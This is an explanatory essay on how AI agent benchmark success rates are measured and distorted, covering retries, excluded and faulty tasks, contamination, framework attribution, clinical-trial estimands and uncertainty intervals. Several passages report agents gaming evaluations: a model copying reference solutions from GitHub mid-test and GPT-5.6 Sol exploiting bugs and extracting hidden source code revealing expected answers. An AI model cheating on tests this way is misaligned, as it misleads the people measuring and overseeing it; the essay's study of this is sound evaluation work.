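Automatic retries can introduce a similar bias without anyone choosing which runs to repeat. *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for UK AISI's testing software Inspect, gives the example of an agent with a bug that only certain inputs trigger. Those inputs get more attempts, so they may have a higher chance of success. Inspect records the original error whenever it retries a task, so testers can check for this bias afterwards.

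Even a fair rule for choosing which runs to repeat can favour short ones. Grabowski's *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper* quotes a warning from the model's developers that restarting interrupted responses from scratch makes short responses more common, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption.

Restarting runs after outages can bias an agent's measured success rate, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a quick approach, which takes one hour and succeeds in 40% of runs, and a slow one, which takes eight hours and succeeds in 80%. Its true success rate is 60%. If each hour carries a 5% chance of an outage, 95% of the quick runs finish but only 66% of the slow ones do. Restarting interrupted runs from scratch until they finish would therefore give a measured success rate of about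 56%. Resuming each run from a saved state would avoid this bias.

### Tasks left out of SWE-bench Verified

A fault that affects a task every time, such as a missing software package, can lead a developer to drop the whole task, as OpenAI did with 23 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The two scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, 54.6% without those tasks and 52.1% with them counted as failures, are consistent, since 54.6% of 477 is 260.4 and dividing that by 500 gives 52.1%. (No whole number of solved tasks out of 477 rounds to 54.6%, so the score is probably an average over several runs.)

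Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% on the same 477 tasks but gave no second figure. The score would be 71.5% if the 23 omitted tasks counted as failures and 76.1% if they counted as successes.

OpenAI left 23 tasks out of its evaluations of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 because the tasks' known solutions did not run reliably on its machines. This is easier to defend than dropping tasks that a model failed, since the reason does not depend on how the models performed. OpenAI named all 23 tasks and used the same list for both models, so comparing the two is fair. Comparing either with a model from another developer is harder, because Anthropic omitted fewer tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and none for its later models.

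People who quote the scores later can easily overlook a difference in the tasks counted. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The first number matches GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. If the second covers all 500, the gain on the full set could be between 4.8 and 9.4 points, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks GPT-5 would have solved.

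Epoch AI omits 16 tasks, typically because their tests need network access or their specified software versions conflict. Such problems are often fixable. Anthropic repaired the tasks it had omitted, so it no longer needed an adjusted score.

### Audits of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench

Many faulty tasks run without error, so testers find them only by comparing the instructions, the grader and the agents' work. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to do this for all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and human maintainers reviewed every proposed repair. The audit led to repairs in 28 tasks. In 16 of them, the instructions and tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had unsuitable resources or environments, and some tasks had more than one problem.

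The automated auditor was useful but far from sufficient. Its published accuracy implies that it flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired.

Repairing the tasks raised some success rates sharply. Across all the agents, the rate rose from zero to 53.3% on `sam-cell-seg` and from 5% to 80% on `polyglot-c-py`. Before the audit, a developer could easily have called `sam-cell-seg` a bottleneck task and reasonably left it out, but it would have been wrong to attribute the failures to the model.

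Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents before and after the repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, and moved up three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents strong enough to solve them. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one implementation. In 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not mention. The other seven had various problems.

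One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool recognise Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the instructions, so a working solution fails if it uses any other name. The same failure would occur in every framework unless the model guessed the name or already knew it.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises this audit as showing that test flaws caused 59.4% of o3's failures. However, OpenAI counted flawed tasks, and a model can fail a flawed task for reasons unrelated to the flaw. The 59.4% also applies only to the audited tasks, which were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. The true share could be higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

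OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Human-supervised AI agents had found 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers had identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

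Dan and colleagues audited the same 731 tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89, or 66% in total. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks gave wrong results. For 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, and in many cases this just meant running fewer unrelated tests. The share of "faulty" tasks depends on how serious a problem has to be before auditors count it.

### Why auditing only failed tasks raises scores

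A faulty grader can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. An audit of failed tasks finds only the first kind of error, so correcting those errors can only raise the score.

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader failed five correct solutions and passed five incorrect ones, so the true score is also 60. An auditor who checks only the 40 failures will find the five correct solutions and raise the score to 65. Dropping those five tasks instead of regrading them gives 60/95, or 63.2%, which is also too high.

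The Terminal-Bench repairs show this pattern on real tasks. The table groups the 28 repaired tasks by their success rate before repair and gives each group's average change, calculated from the published rates.

| Success rate before repair | Tasks | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 13 | +28.1 points |
| 20% to below 50% | 5 | +7.3 points |
| 50% or more | 10 | −2.5 points |

Chance alone would produce a weak version of this pattern, since unusually low results tend to rise in new runs and unusually high ones tend to fall, but it can't explain an average rise of 28 points. At least one of the falls also has a clear cause. On `overfull-hbox`, a broken environment had left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted work that the repaired grader rejects. After the repair, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. An audit that began with the failures would probably have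 missed this fault, because agents passed the task more than half the time.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many tasks accept wrong solutions. The SWE-Bench Pro audit checked for this problem, and engineers marked weak tests as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

The scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 raise a similar concern, because an audit guided by an agent's failures is more likely to fix the faults that hurt that agent. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by examining the failures of four agents. One of them, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, then solved 99.4% of the revised benchmark.

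However, this step accounts for only 39 of the 200 tasks that the main audits flagged. The others came from comparing every task's instructions, tests and reference solution, without using any agent's results. Dan and colleagues also discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak, and had a second engineer check each of the audit's repairs by solving the task from the new instructions alone. The 99.4% may be slightly too high, but the audit was not one-sided.

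### Scores near 97% on a faulty benchmark

By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. These scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the maximum score would be 83.6%, but 17 of the 88 entries on the leaderboard scored higher. Opus failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

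An agent can pass a test with hidden requirements if its model saw the solution during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions did not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included the detail that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall particular tasks, all three reproduced details of the original fixes, in some cases almost word for word.

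Agents can also look up solutions during the test. In an early trial on SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. To prevent this on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI removes each project's later history and blocks network access. Vals AI runs its agents in isolated sandboxes but does not state on its leaderboard page whether they can reach the internet.

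Other explanations are more innocent. A strong model may infer an unstated name from the conventions of the surrounding code. OpenAI's engineers described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some were passable, and o3 may have solved some of them occasionally in its 64 runs. The benchmark's maintainers have also fixed many problems with its environments, though this would not remove a hidden requirement from a test.

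*BenchChecker* (2026) tries to measure the effect by excluding tasks it identifies as contaminated. The success rates of ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, enough to lower a score of 75% to about 66%. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, all ten agents' rates fell by more than 20%. Many of those agents used Claude 4 models, so the figures may not apply to the models that now score 97%.

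Contamination probably explains a substantial part of the scores near 97%, but the total score doesn't show how much. Opus 5 must have passed at least 40 of the 55 tasks that all 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data had failed. The tasks it passed are therefore possible for a model to pass, but Opus 5 may have passed some of them by remembering the repair.

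## When leaving out the model's failures is justified

A crashed server is a good reason to exclude a run, but developers also want to exclude failures that they attribute to the model. A company that sells a framework has an understandable motive. It didn't train the model and cannot repair it, and its customers may be able to switch to another one. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The model cannot do these tasks in any framework.
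2. Failures on these tasks therefore reveal nothing about the framework.
3. A better model will remove them.
4. The success rate on the remaining tasks therefore measures the framework.

### The developer's argument

A developer can sometimes know before the first run that a task is beyond a model. *When Agents Fail* left its DeepSeek model out of the two benchmarks that require reading images because the model cannot read them, not because of any test result. Even this limit applies only to some frameworks, since a framework could send each image to another model and pass on a written description. Developers usually have weaker evidence, such as five failures in their own framework. MiniMax M3's results on LOCA-Bench show that even results from three frameworks can be misleading.

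If the developer in the 20-task example is right that no framework would help this model with the four hard tasks, the results on those tasks cannot favour one framework over another. Suppose a minimal framework with the same model succeeds in 58 of the 100 runs and the developer's framework in 62. Dropping the four tasks raises the rates to 72.5% and 77.5%. The developer's lead grows from 4 percentage points to 5, but the ratio between the two rates stays the same. Leaving the tasks out does little harm in this comparison because both frameworks lose the same ones.

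An inevitable failure can still reveal something about the framework, because the framework affects how the agent fails. One framework may stop early and hand the task back to the user, while another lets the agent use its whole budget and do damage. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. It also points out that a coding agent that deletes an entire project branch poses a very different risk from one that makes a minor syntax error. A success rate counts these failures equally, and excluding them leaves the damage out of the results entirely.

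A better model often does help. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, it noted that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, so many of today's failures will probably disappear.

However, a better framework might prevent the same failures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a project that automatically improved the framework around GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. A developer who had attributed all the original failures to the model would have been wrong to rule out improving the framework, even if the next model would also have done better.

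The next model may also need a different framework. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a LangChain result in which a framework tuned for one model scored lower with another. They add that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, but did not remove them. The Claude Code example is weaker evidence that strong models need elaborate frameworks, since a company may have other reasons to keep developing its product.

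The developer can test part of the prediction immediately by running the excluded tasks with a stronger model in the same framework. If the stronger model succeeds, the framework doesn't make those tasks impossible, but the weaker model might still have succeeded in a different framework.

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The developer's framework succeeds in 77.5% of runs on the remaining tasks, but the minimal framework succeeds in 72.5%, so the model evidently needs little help with most of them. The 5-point difference is a better measure of the developer's framework than the 77.5%, and the developer can't calculate that difference without testing the minimal framework.

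### Three claims and what each requires

A developer might use the same 77.5% to support a claim about the framework, the model or the complete system, but each claim requires a different quantity. In the table, p(m, h, t, b) is again the probability that model m in framework h succeeds at task t with budget b, and h₀ is a baseline framework.

| Claim | Quantity | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| What this framework adds | Average of p(m, h, t, b) − p(m, h₀, t, b) over the tasks | The same model, tasks and budget in both frameworks |
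| What this model can do | For each task, the highest p(m, h, t, b) over the frameworks in H and budgets in B | Several good frameworks, with large budgets |
| How often this system will finish a user's task | Average of p(m, h, t, b) over the user's mix of tasks | The user's framework, budget and services, counting every run |

To measure what a framework adds, a tester has to hold everything else constant. Zhu and colleagues, who want to compare models, liken this to a wind tunnel, which fixes the density, temperature and speed of the air so that engineers can compare two wing shapes. A framework developer would hold the model constant instead. Controlled conditions differ from real use, so a customer can't tell from a 5-point advantage in such a test how often the agent will finish its work.

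Before claiming what a model can do, testers need to try to get the best performance out of it, which they call elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

Choosing the best result for each task afterwards also favours lucky runs. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it calculated a time horizon of about 10 hours for an imaginary agent that matched the best agent on each task, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that the higher figure was biased upwards because the method selected whichever agent had been luckiest on each task.

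Reliability is how often the system will finish a user's task, so a claim about it must count every run. The user gets no result from a failed run, whichever component was at fault. According to METR's January 2026 note, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring performance at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. A test with 20 tasks is much too small for that, even before four are dropped.

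The same failed call can matter for one claim and not for another. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tests models that run companies in a simulated supply chain. In its first round, 22 of the 288 calls to DeepSeek failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna. The software treated each failure as an order of zero and a rule violation, which made the models look like worse managers than they were. Someone studying how a model manages stock should separate these failures from its decisions, but a missing order is still a problem for someone who wants to run a company with the system.

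Calling all of these failures infrastructure errors would also be too generous to the models. Luna's failures came from a limit on requests per minute and disappeared once the software stayed within that limit. But in a later round, DeepSeek failed seven times because it used all 12,000 of its output tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting how often "the agent never decided" as a separate number.

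A developer can still make an honest reliability claim about a narrower set of tasks if the framework can identify the other tasks before it starts them. For example, if the framework rejects every task that requires reading an image, users can send those tasks elsewhere. The developer can then report the success rate on the tasks the framework accepts, along with the share it rejects. Excluding tasks based on the result of a run doesn't help users in this way, because they learn that a task was unsuitable only after the agent has failed.

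### The same problem in clinical trials

A randomised trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo by chance, but some patients then stop the treatment or need additional medicine. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group, much as the overall success rate counts every scheduled run. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the patients who completed the treatment as planned. If side effects make the sickest patients stop taking the drug, the remaining patients will look healthier even if the drug did nothing for them.

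Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, call per-protocol analysis biased, but they also argue that counting everyone does not answer every useful question. In PIONEER-1, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, 19.7% of patients on placebo took additional medicine to lower their blood sugar, compared with 4.0% to 9.1% of those on semaglutide, depending on the dose. Comparing the groups as they were shows the effect of starting semaglutide when doctors can add other drugs, but not how well semaglutide would have worked if nobody had taken those drugs.

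Researchers disagree about whether both results belong in the main text of a journal article. Troxel and colleagues recommended that the main text include only the effect of being assigned the treatment. Keene and colleagues object that this could move a trial's main planned result to the supplementary material. Three of those five objectors work for drug companies, which may prefer to publish the effect of a drug taken as intended. Still, a European guideline for diabetes trials also calls for an estimate of what would have happened without the additional medicine.

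It is similarly reasonable for a framework developer to want to separate its product from the model, as long as it defines what it wants to measure. In drug trials, researchers call this target an estimand. ICH, an international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, requires them to define it before the trial (*Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, E9(R1), 2019). The definition has to state how the researchers will handle intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug, taking another medicine or dying, which happen after treatment begins and affect the meaning or existence of the measurements.

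*The estimands framework*, an introduction to the guideline, notes that researchers can handle each kind of event differently within one study. An agent tester could therefore count running out of steps as a failure but ask what would have happened without a provider outage.

### Applying the guideline to the step limit

In the invented example, 62 of the 100 runs succeeded, 24 ended without success and 14 reached the 40-step limit. Three of ICH's strategies handle these 14 runs differently, and each answers a different question.

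| Strategy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | How often does the agent succeed within 40 steps? | 62% |
| Hypothetical | How often would it succeed with a higher limit? | Between 62% and 76%, unless the engineer continues some runs |
| Principal stratum | How often does it succeed on tasks that it would reliably finish within 40 steps? | Unknown without results for each task |

A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. For example, ICH says that when a patient stops a drug because of its toxicity, a trial can count this as "another mode of failure". Reaching the step limit without success can be counted the same way. ICH also warns that being unable to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that the patient could not have done well on it. Similarly, an agent that uses all its steps might never have succeeded, even with more steps.

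Under a hypothetical strategy, the tester estimates what would have happened without the event. The tester has to specify the alternative, since removing the limit is different from raising it to 80 steps or letting a person offer advice. ICH says that interest in estimating results as if a side effect had not occurred usually depends on why things would be different in clinical practice. By the same reasoning, an 80-step estimate is useful to a customer who will allow 80 steps, but much less useful to one who will keep the limit at 40.

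A principal stratum is a group defined by how its members would respond to a treatment, such as the patients who could tolerate a drug. For an agent, it could be the tasks that the agent would reliably finish within 40 steps. Dropping the 14 exhausted runs doesn't isolate these tasks, because the remaining 86 runs still include nine failures on the four hard tasks.

ICH distinguishes a principal stratum from the patients who happened to complete a treatment. Patients who complete one treatment may differ from those who complete another, so comparing the two groups mixes the effects of the treatments with differences between the patients. DeepAgents ranked ahead of OpenCode on LOCA-Bench for the same reason when only valid completions counted. A fair comparison would use the tasks that the model can reliably finish in both frameworks.

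Some step limits resemble the end of a clinical trial. When a trial ends before a patient has reached the outcome of interest, ICH treats the later outcome as missing data, not as an intercurrent event. Similarly, if a tester stops runs at 40 steps to save money but customers will allow 200, the later outcomes of those runs are missing data. If customers have the same 40-step limit, the limit is part of the system. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction: a tight token budget can invalidate a claim about an agent's general ability at cyberattacks, but it belongs in a test of one particular model, framework and budget.

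### Agent runs can be repeated

An engineer can usually reset the test environment and give the same task to the same model in another framework or with a higher limit. A doctor cannot return a patient to the first day of a trial and try the other treatment under identical conditions, so medical researchers have to estimate what would have happened from other patients and from assumptions they often can't check.

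An untested exclusion is harder to excuse because the engineer can test it. They can find the tasks that the agent finishes in both frameworks and compare the frameworks on those tasks in new runs. They can also let some runs that reached the limit continue past it.

The engineer also can't always repeat a run, because it may be impossible to reset a live website or retrieve a model that its developer has replaced. If an agent sends a wrong refund to a real customer, rerunning the task in a test environment can help explain the mistake, but the original run still counts against the system's reliability.

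### The opposite error in tests of dangerous capabilities

A company selling an agent benefits from a high success rate, and an inflated rate can mislead its customers. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a rate that is too low can be the greater problem. If a badly written prompt stops a model from completing a simulated cyberattack, the tester may conclude that the model is safe, and someone with a better framework may later show that it isn't.

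Kirgis and colleagues list several causes of such underestimates, including missing tools, refusals scored as failures and grading errors. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks led it to underestimate agents' consistency over five attempts by nearly 50%. The agents' logs also showed kinds of failure that would probably be catastrophic in real use, so a corrected score would not have shown that the agents were safe to deploy.

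METR's (2024) guidelines for measuring dangerous capabilities are meant to estimate what a model could do after moderate further improvement. They divide failures into three categories. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for the task at hand, but it might cause problems elsewhere. Running out of budget can fall into any of these categories, depending on the reason.

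| Why the budget ran out | Category | How METR handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester set the token or time limit incorrectly | Spurious | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| The agent knowingly chose an approach unlikely to fit the budget | Spurious | The same |
| The agent checked every step too carefully | Tradeoff | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and count any remaining failures |
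| The agent misjudged costs, sometimes too high and sometimes too low | Real | Try to fix it on practice tasks and count any remaining failures |

Counting a failed run as a success makes sense here because METR wants to know what the model might do once someone has fixed the problem. It would be indefensible in a reliability claim. METR's guidelines also forbid testers from using their discretion over exclusions to lower the total score, and a significantly lower score after removing or repeating runs is treated as evidence of gaming. A buyer worried about exaggerated reliability should instead be suspicious when exclusions raise the score.

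METR acknowledges in its guidelines that a "real" failure may come from an insufficiently sophisticated framework rather than a capability limit, if better tools would take a lot of work to build. METR called its recommendations "reasoned guesses" and had not yet tested the whole procedure. In its guide to the evaluations, it also acknowledges that treating too many failures as spurious overstates what a model can do, while missing fixable ones understates it.

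In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. A small amount of work on the framework had already improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Evaluators reportedly considered about 70% of the observed failures spurious. A METR employee cautioned that this category was broad and estimated, from earlier models, that a small effort would fix about half of them. On those figures, roughly a third of all the failures might have been easy to remove, so the measured scores were a poor guide to the models' maximum ability.

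The effect was smaller in the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year later. METR reviewed failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding these tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures. But a bias towards higher capability is cautious in a safety assessment, and METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk held with either figure. The exclusion also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so it barely changed the comparison between the two models.

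METR also checked whether its own framework was limiting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. The model did significantly worse in OpenAI's Codex framework, with an estimated time horizon of less than an hour, though METR could not use exactly the same tasks. Someone who tested the model only in its developer's framework could therefore have underestimated its time horizon by more than half.

The choice of rule mattered far more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them removed much of the evidence about the hardest work and left no data for several informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate of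 71 hours had a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

### Is the split artificial?

Dividing an agent's failures between the model and the framework may seem artificial, because customers use the agent as a single system. Some failures, such as the failure of Codex's helper agent, depend on both.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that this objection describes deployed agents, but reply that a test meant to compare models still has to isolate the model's contribution, because readers can't tell which model is better from a ranking that mixes models with undisclosed frameworks. Testers can hold the framework constant or vary it systematically, but they should disclose it either way. People who deploy agents can still judge the whole system and take full credit for improvements to the framework.

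The reply is convincing for comparisons between groups of runs, but it doesn't justify attributing each failed run to one component. An agronomist can measure how much a new seed raises the average harvest across many fields without knowing whether the seed or the soil ruined a particular plant. Similarly, a framework developer can run its product and a baseline on every task with the same models and report the difference in success rates, without excluding the model's failures.

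That difference may still depend heavily on the model, as the difference between OpenCode and Codex CLI did on the long repair tasks. An average over several models could therefore mislead a customer who uses only one of them.

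## How to report the rate and what remains uncertain

A developer can publish a conditional success rate honestly if readers can reconstruct it from the full set of runs. For the invented 20-task example, this takes one headline figure and a few small tables. Readers also need to know how far off the rate could be, and a standard confidence interval covers only part of that uncertainty.

### A complete report for the 20-task example

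The first line gives the overall success rate and the conditions: the agent succeeded in 62 of 100 scheduled runs (62%), with five runs on each of 20 tasks and a limit of 40 steps per run. The engineer also lists the model and framework versions and the test dates, say 9 to 11 November.

The next part puts every scheduled run in exactly one category, so the counts add up to 100.

| Outcome | All runs | Four tasks never completed | Other 16 tasks |
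|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Step-limit exhaustion | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Suspected framework failure | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Infrastructure error | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The framework failures are only "suspected" because the engineer has read the logs but has not tried the same model in another framework. Some runs could fit two categories. For example, a run might run out of steps after the framework mangled a tool call. The engineer needs a written rule for these cases so that no run counts twice.

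Results for each task belong in the report too. Suppose the 62 successes fell as follows.

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The engineer reports the exclusions only after that. For each one, the engineer gives the count, the date the exclusion rule was set, and the rate after the exclusion, with its denominator.

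| Exclusion rule, in order | Runs removed | Rule fixed | Success rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 6 | 5 November, before the test | 62/94 (66.0%) |
| All runs of tasks with no success | 20 | 13 November, after the results | 62/74 (83.8%) |
| Remaining step-limit exhaustions | 3 | 13 November, after the results | 62/71 (87.3%) |
| Remaining wrong answers | 3 | 13 November, after the results | 62/68 (91.2%) |

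The date a rule was set matters because nobody can tailor a rule to results that do not exist yet. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, a study of models that have to return data in a fixed format, Verma (2026) excluded settings with fewer than 30 runs and fixed that threshold before the analysis. Verma reports the size of both the main dataset (3,997 attempts) and the full one (4,396).

A rule written after the runs can still be legitimate. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) dropped an entire framework after paying for its runs, because they found that its prompt contained actual tasks from the benchmark. That reason would apply whatever the framework had scored. The engineer's second rule has no such independent reason because it selects tasks by their results.

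Reporting the full success rate beside the conditional one also prevents a common misreading. In a shorter version of their navigation test, Shu and colleagues had a simulated robot leave a building and then travel outdoors. In runs where the robot got out, it completed the outdoor part 71.8% of the time with the fuller framework and 68.3% with the simpler one. Across all runs, the success rates were 30.5% and 14.0%. The fuller framework helped mainly by getting the robot out of the building more often, which a reader who saw only the outdoor figures would miss.

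### Sampling uncertainty

Even if the engineer changed nothing, another 100 runs would probably not produce exactly 62 successes. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed rate p in n independent runs, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.62 and n = 100, the interval is 52% to 71%.

The formula assumes 100 independent runs, but the engineer has five runs on each of only 20 tasks. Runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the result of one run reveals nothing about the others on that task, and 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails. With m runs per task, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

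design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The distribution of successes in the example gives a correlation of about 0.5. The design effect is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 100 runs carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. Putting n = 33.3 into the Wilson formula widens the interval to 45% to 76%.

The wider interval is the right one for a customer whose tasks are similar to these 20 but not the same. Someone who plans to rerun the same 20 tasks faces less uncertainty, because the mix of easy and hard tasks will not change. Their interval is roughly 55% to 69%, which is narrower than the one for independent runs. The report should therefore state whether its interval is for the same tasks or for similar new ones.

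Running the same tasks more times would improve the customer's estimate only slightly. Because runs of the same task are correlated, five runs per task give the equivalent of about 33 independent runs. Increasing that to 50 runs per task would raise the equivalent to only about 39, while adding another 20 tasks with five runs each would raise it to about 67.

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw many artificial samples from their own data, recalculate the result for each one and see how much it varies. For its time horizons, METR resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Verma resamples questions together with all their attempts, and notes that this does not make the chosen questions representative of a wider set. If an agent is tested on 20 tasks that differ from a customer's work, no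 interval can correct for that difference.

### How much single runs vary

Many developers run each task once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such results depend on luck. They tested three models in two frameworks at two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

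In each setting, the best of the ten repetitions scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in a minimal framework, with results from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who ran two such agents only once each could easily mistake luck for a two-point improvement.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how the hardware calculates can still change a word, and the rest of the run builds on that word. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero matched for their first 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so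 a tester who uses it to reduce noise may be measuring a worse agent.

The success rate varies less across repetitions than the formula for independent runs predicts. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the minimal framework, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for 500 independent results. The observed standard deviation was only 1.1 points because every repetition used the same tasks. The published figures imply a within-task correlation of roughly 0.74 for Devstral-2 in that framework and 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in the other, so the correlation of 0.5 in the invented example is realistic.

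Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times each agent must run the benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each agent needs two runs to detect a 5-point improvement, nine for a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement.

These numbers apply to 500 tasks and three open-weight models that are now well behind the best. If a model averages 97% on the same benchmark, its success rate has a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 points, assuming the tasks are independent. Success rates on small benchmarks vary much more. With one run per task, the invented agent's success rate on its 20 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

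Results on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score on one task ranged from zero to 0.679 across runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

With several runs per task, a tester can report two further measures. The first, usually written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

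at least one of k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

all k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Averaging over the 20 tasks gives the following.

| Runs (k) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 30.0% |

Agents with the same average success rate can differ on the two measures. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task with one that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks. Both average 33%. The share of tasks solved at least once is 100% for the first agent and 33% for the second, and the share solved in all three runs is 0% for the first and 33% for the second.

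Success in all k runs measures reliability, which matters to a customer who wants the agent to produce the same report every night. Success in at least one of the k runs is closer to a measure of capability, and it is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct result, such as a test suite that the user trusts. The ordinary success rate is the relevant measure for a customer who gives the agent each task once.

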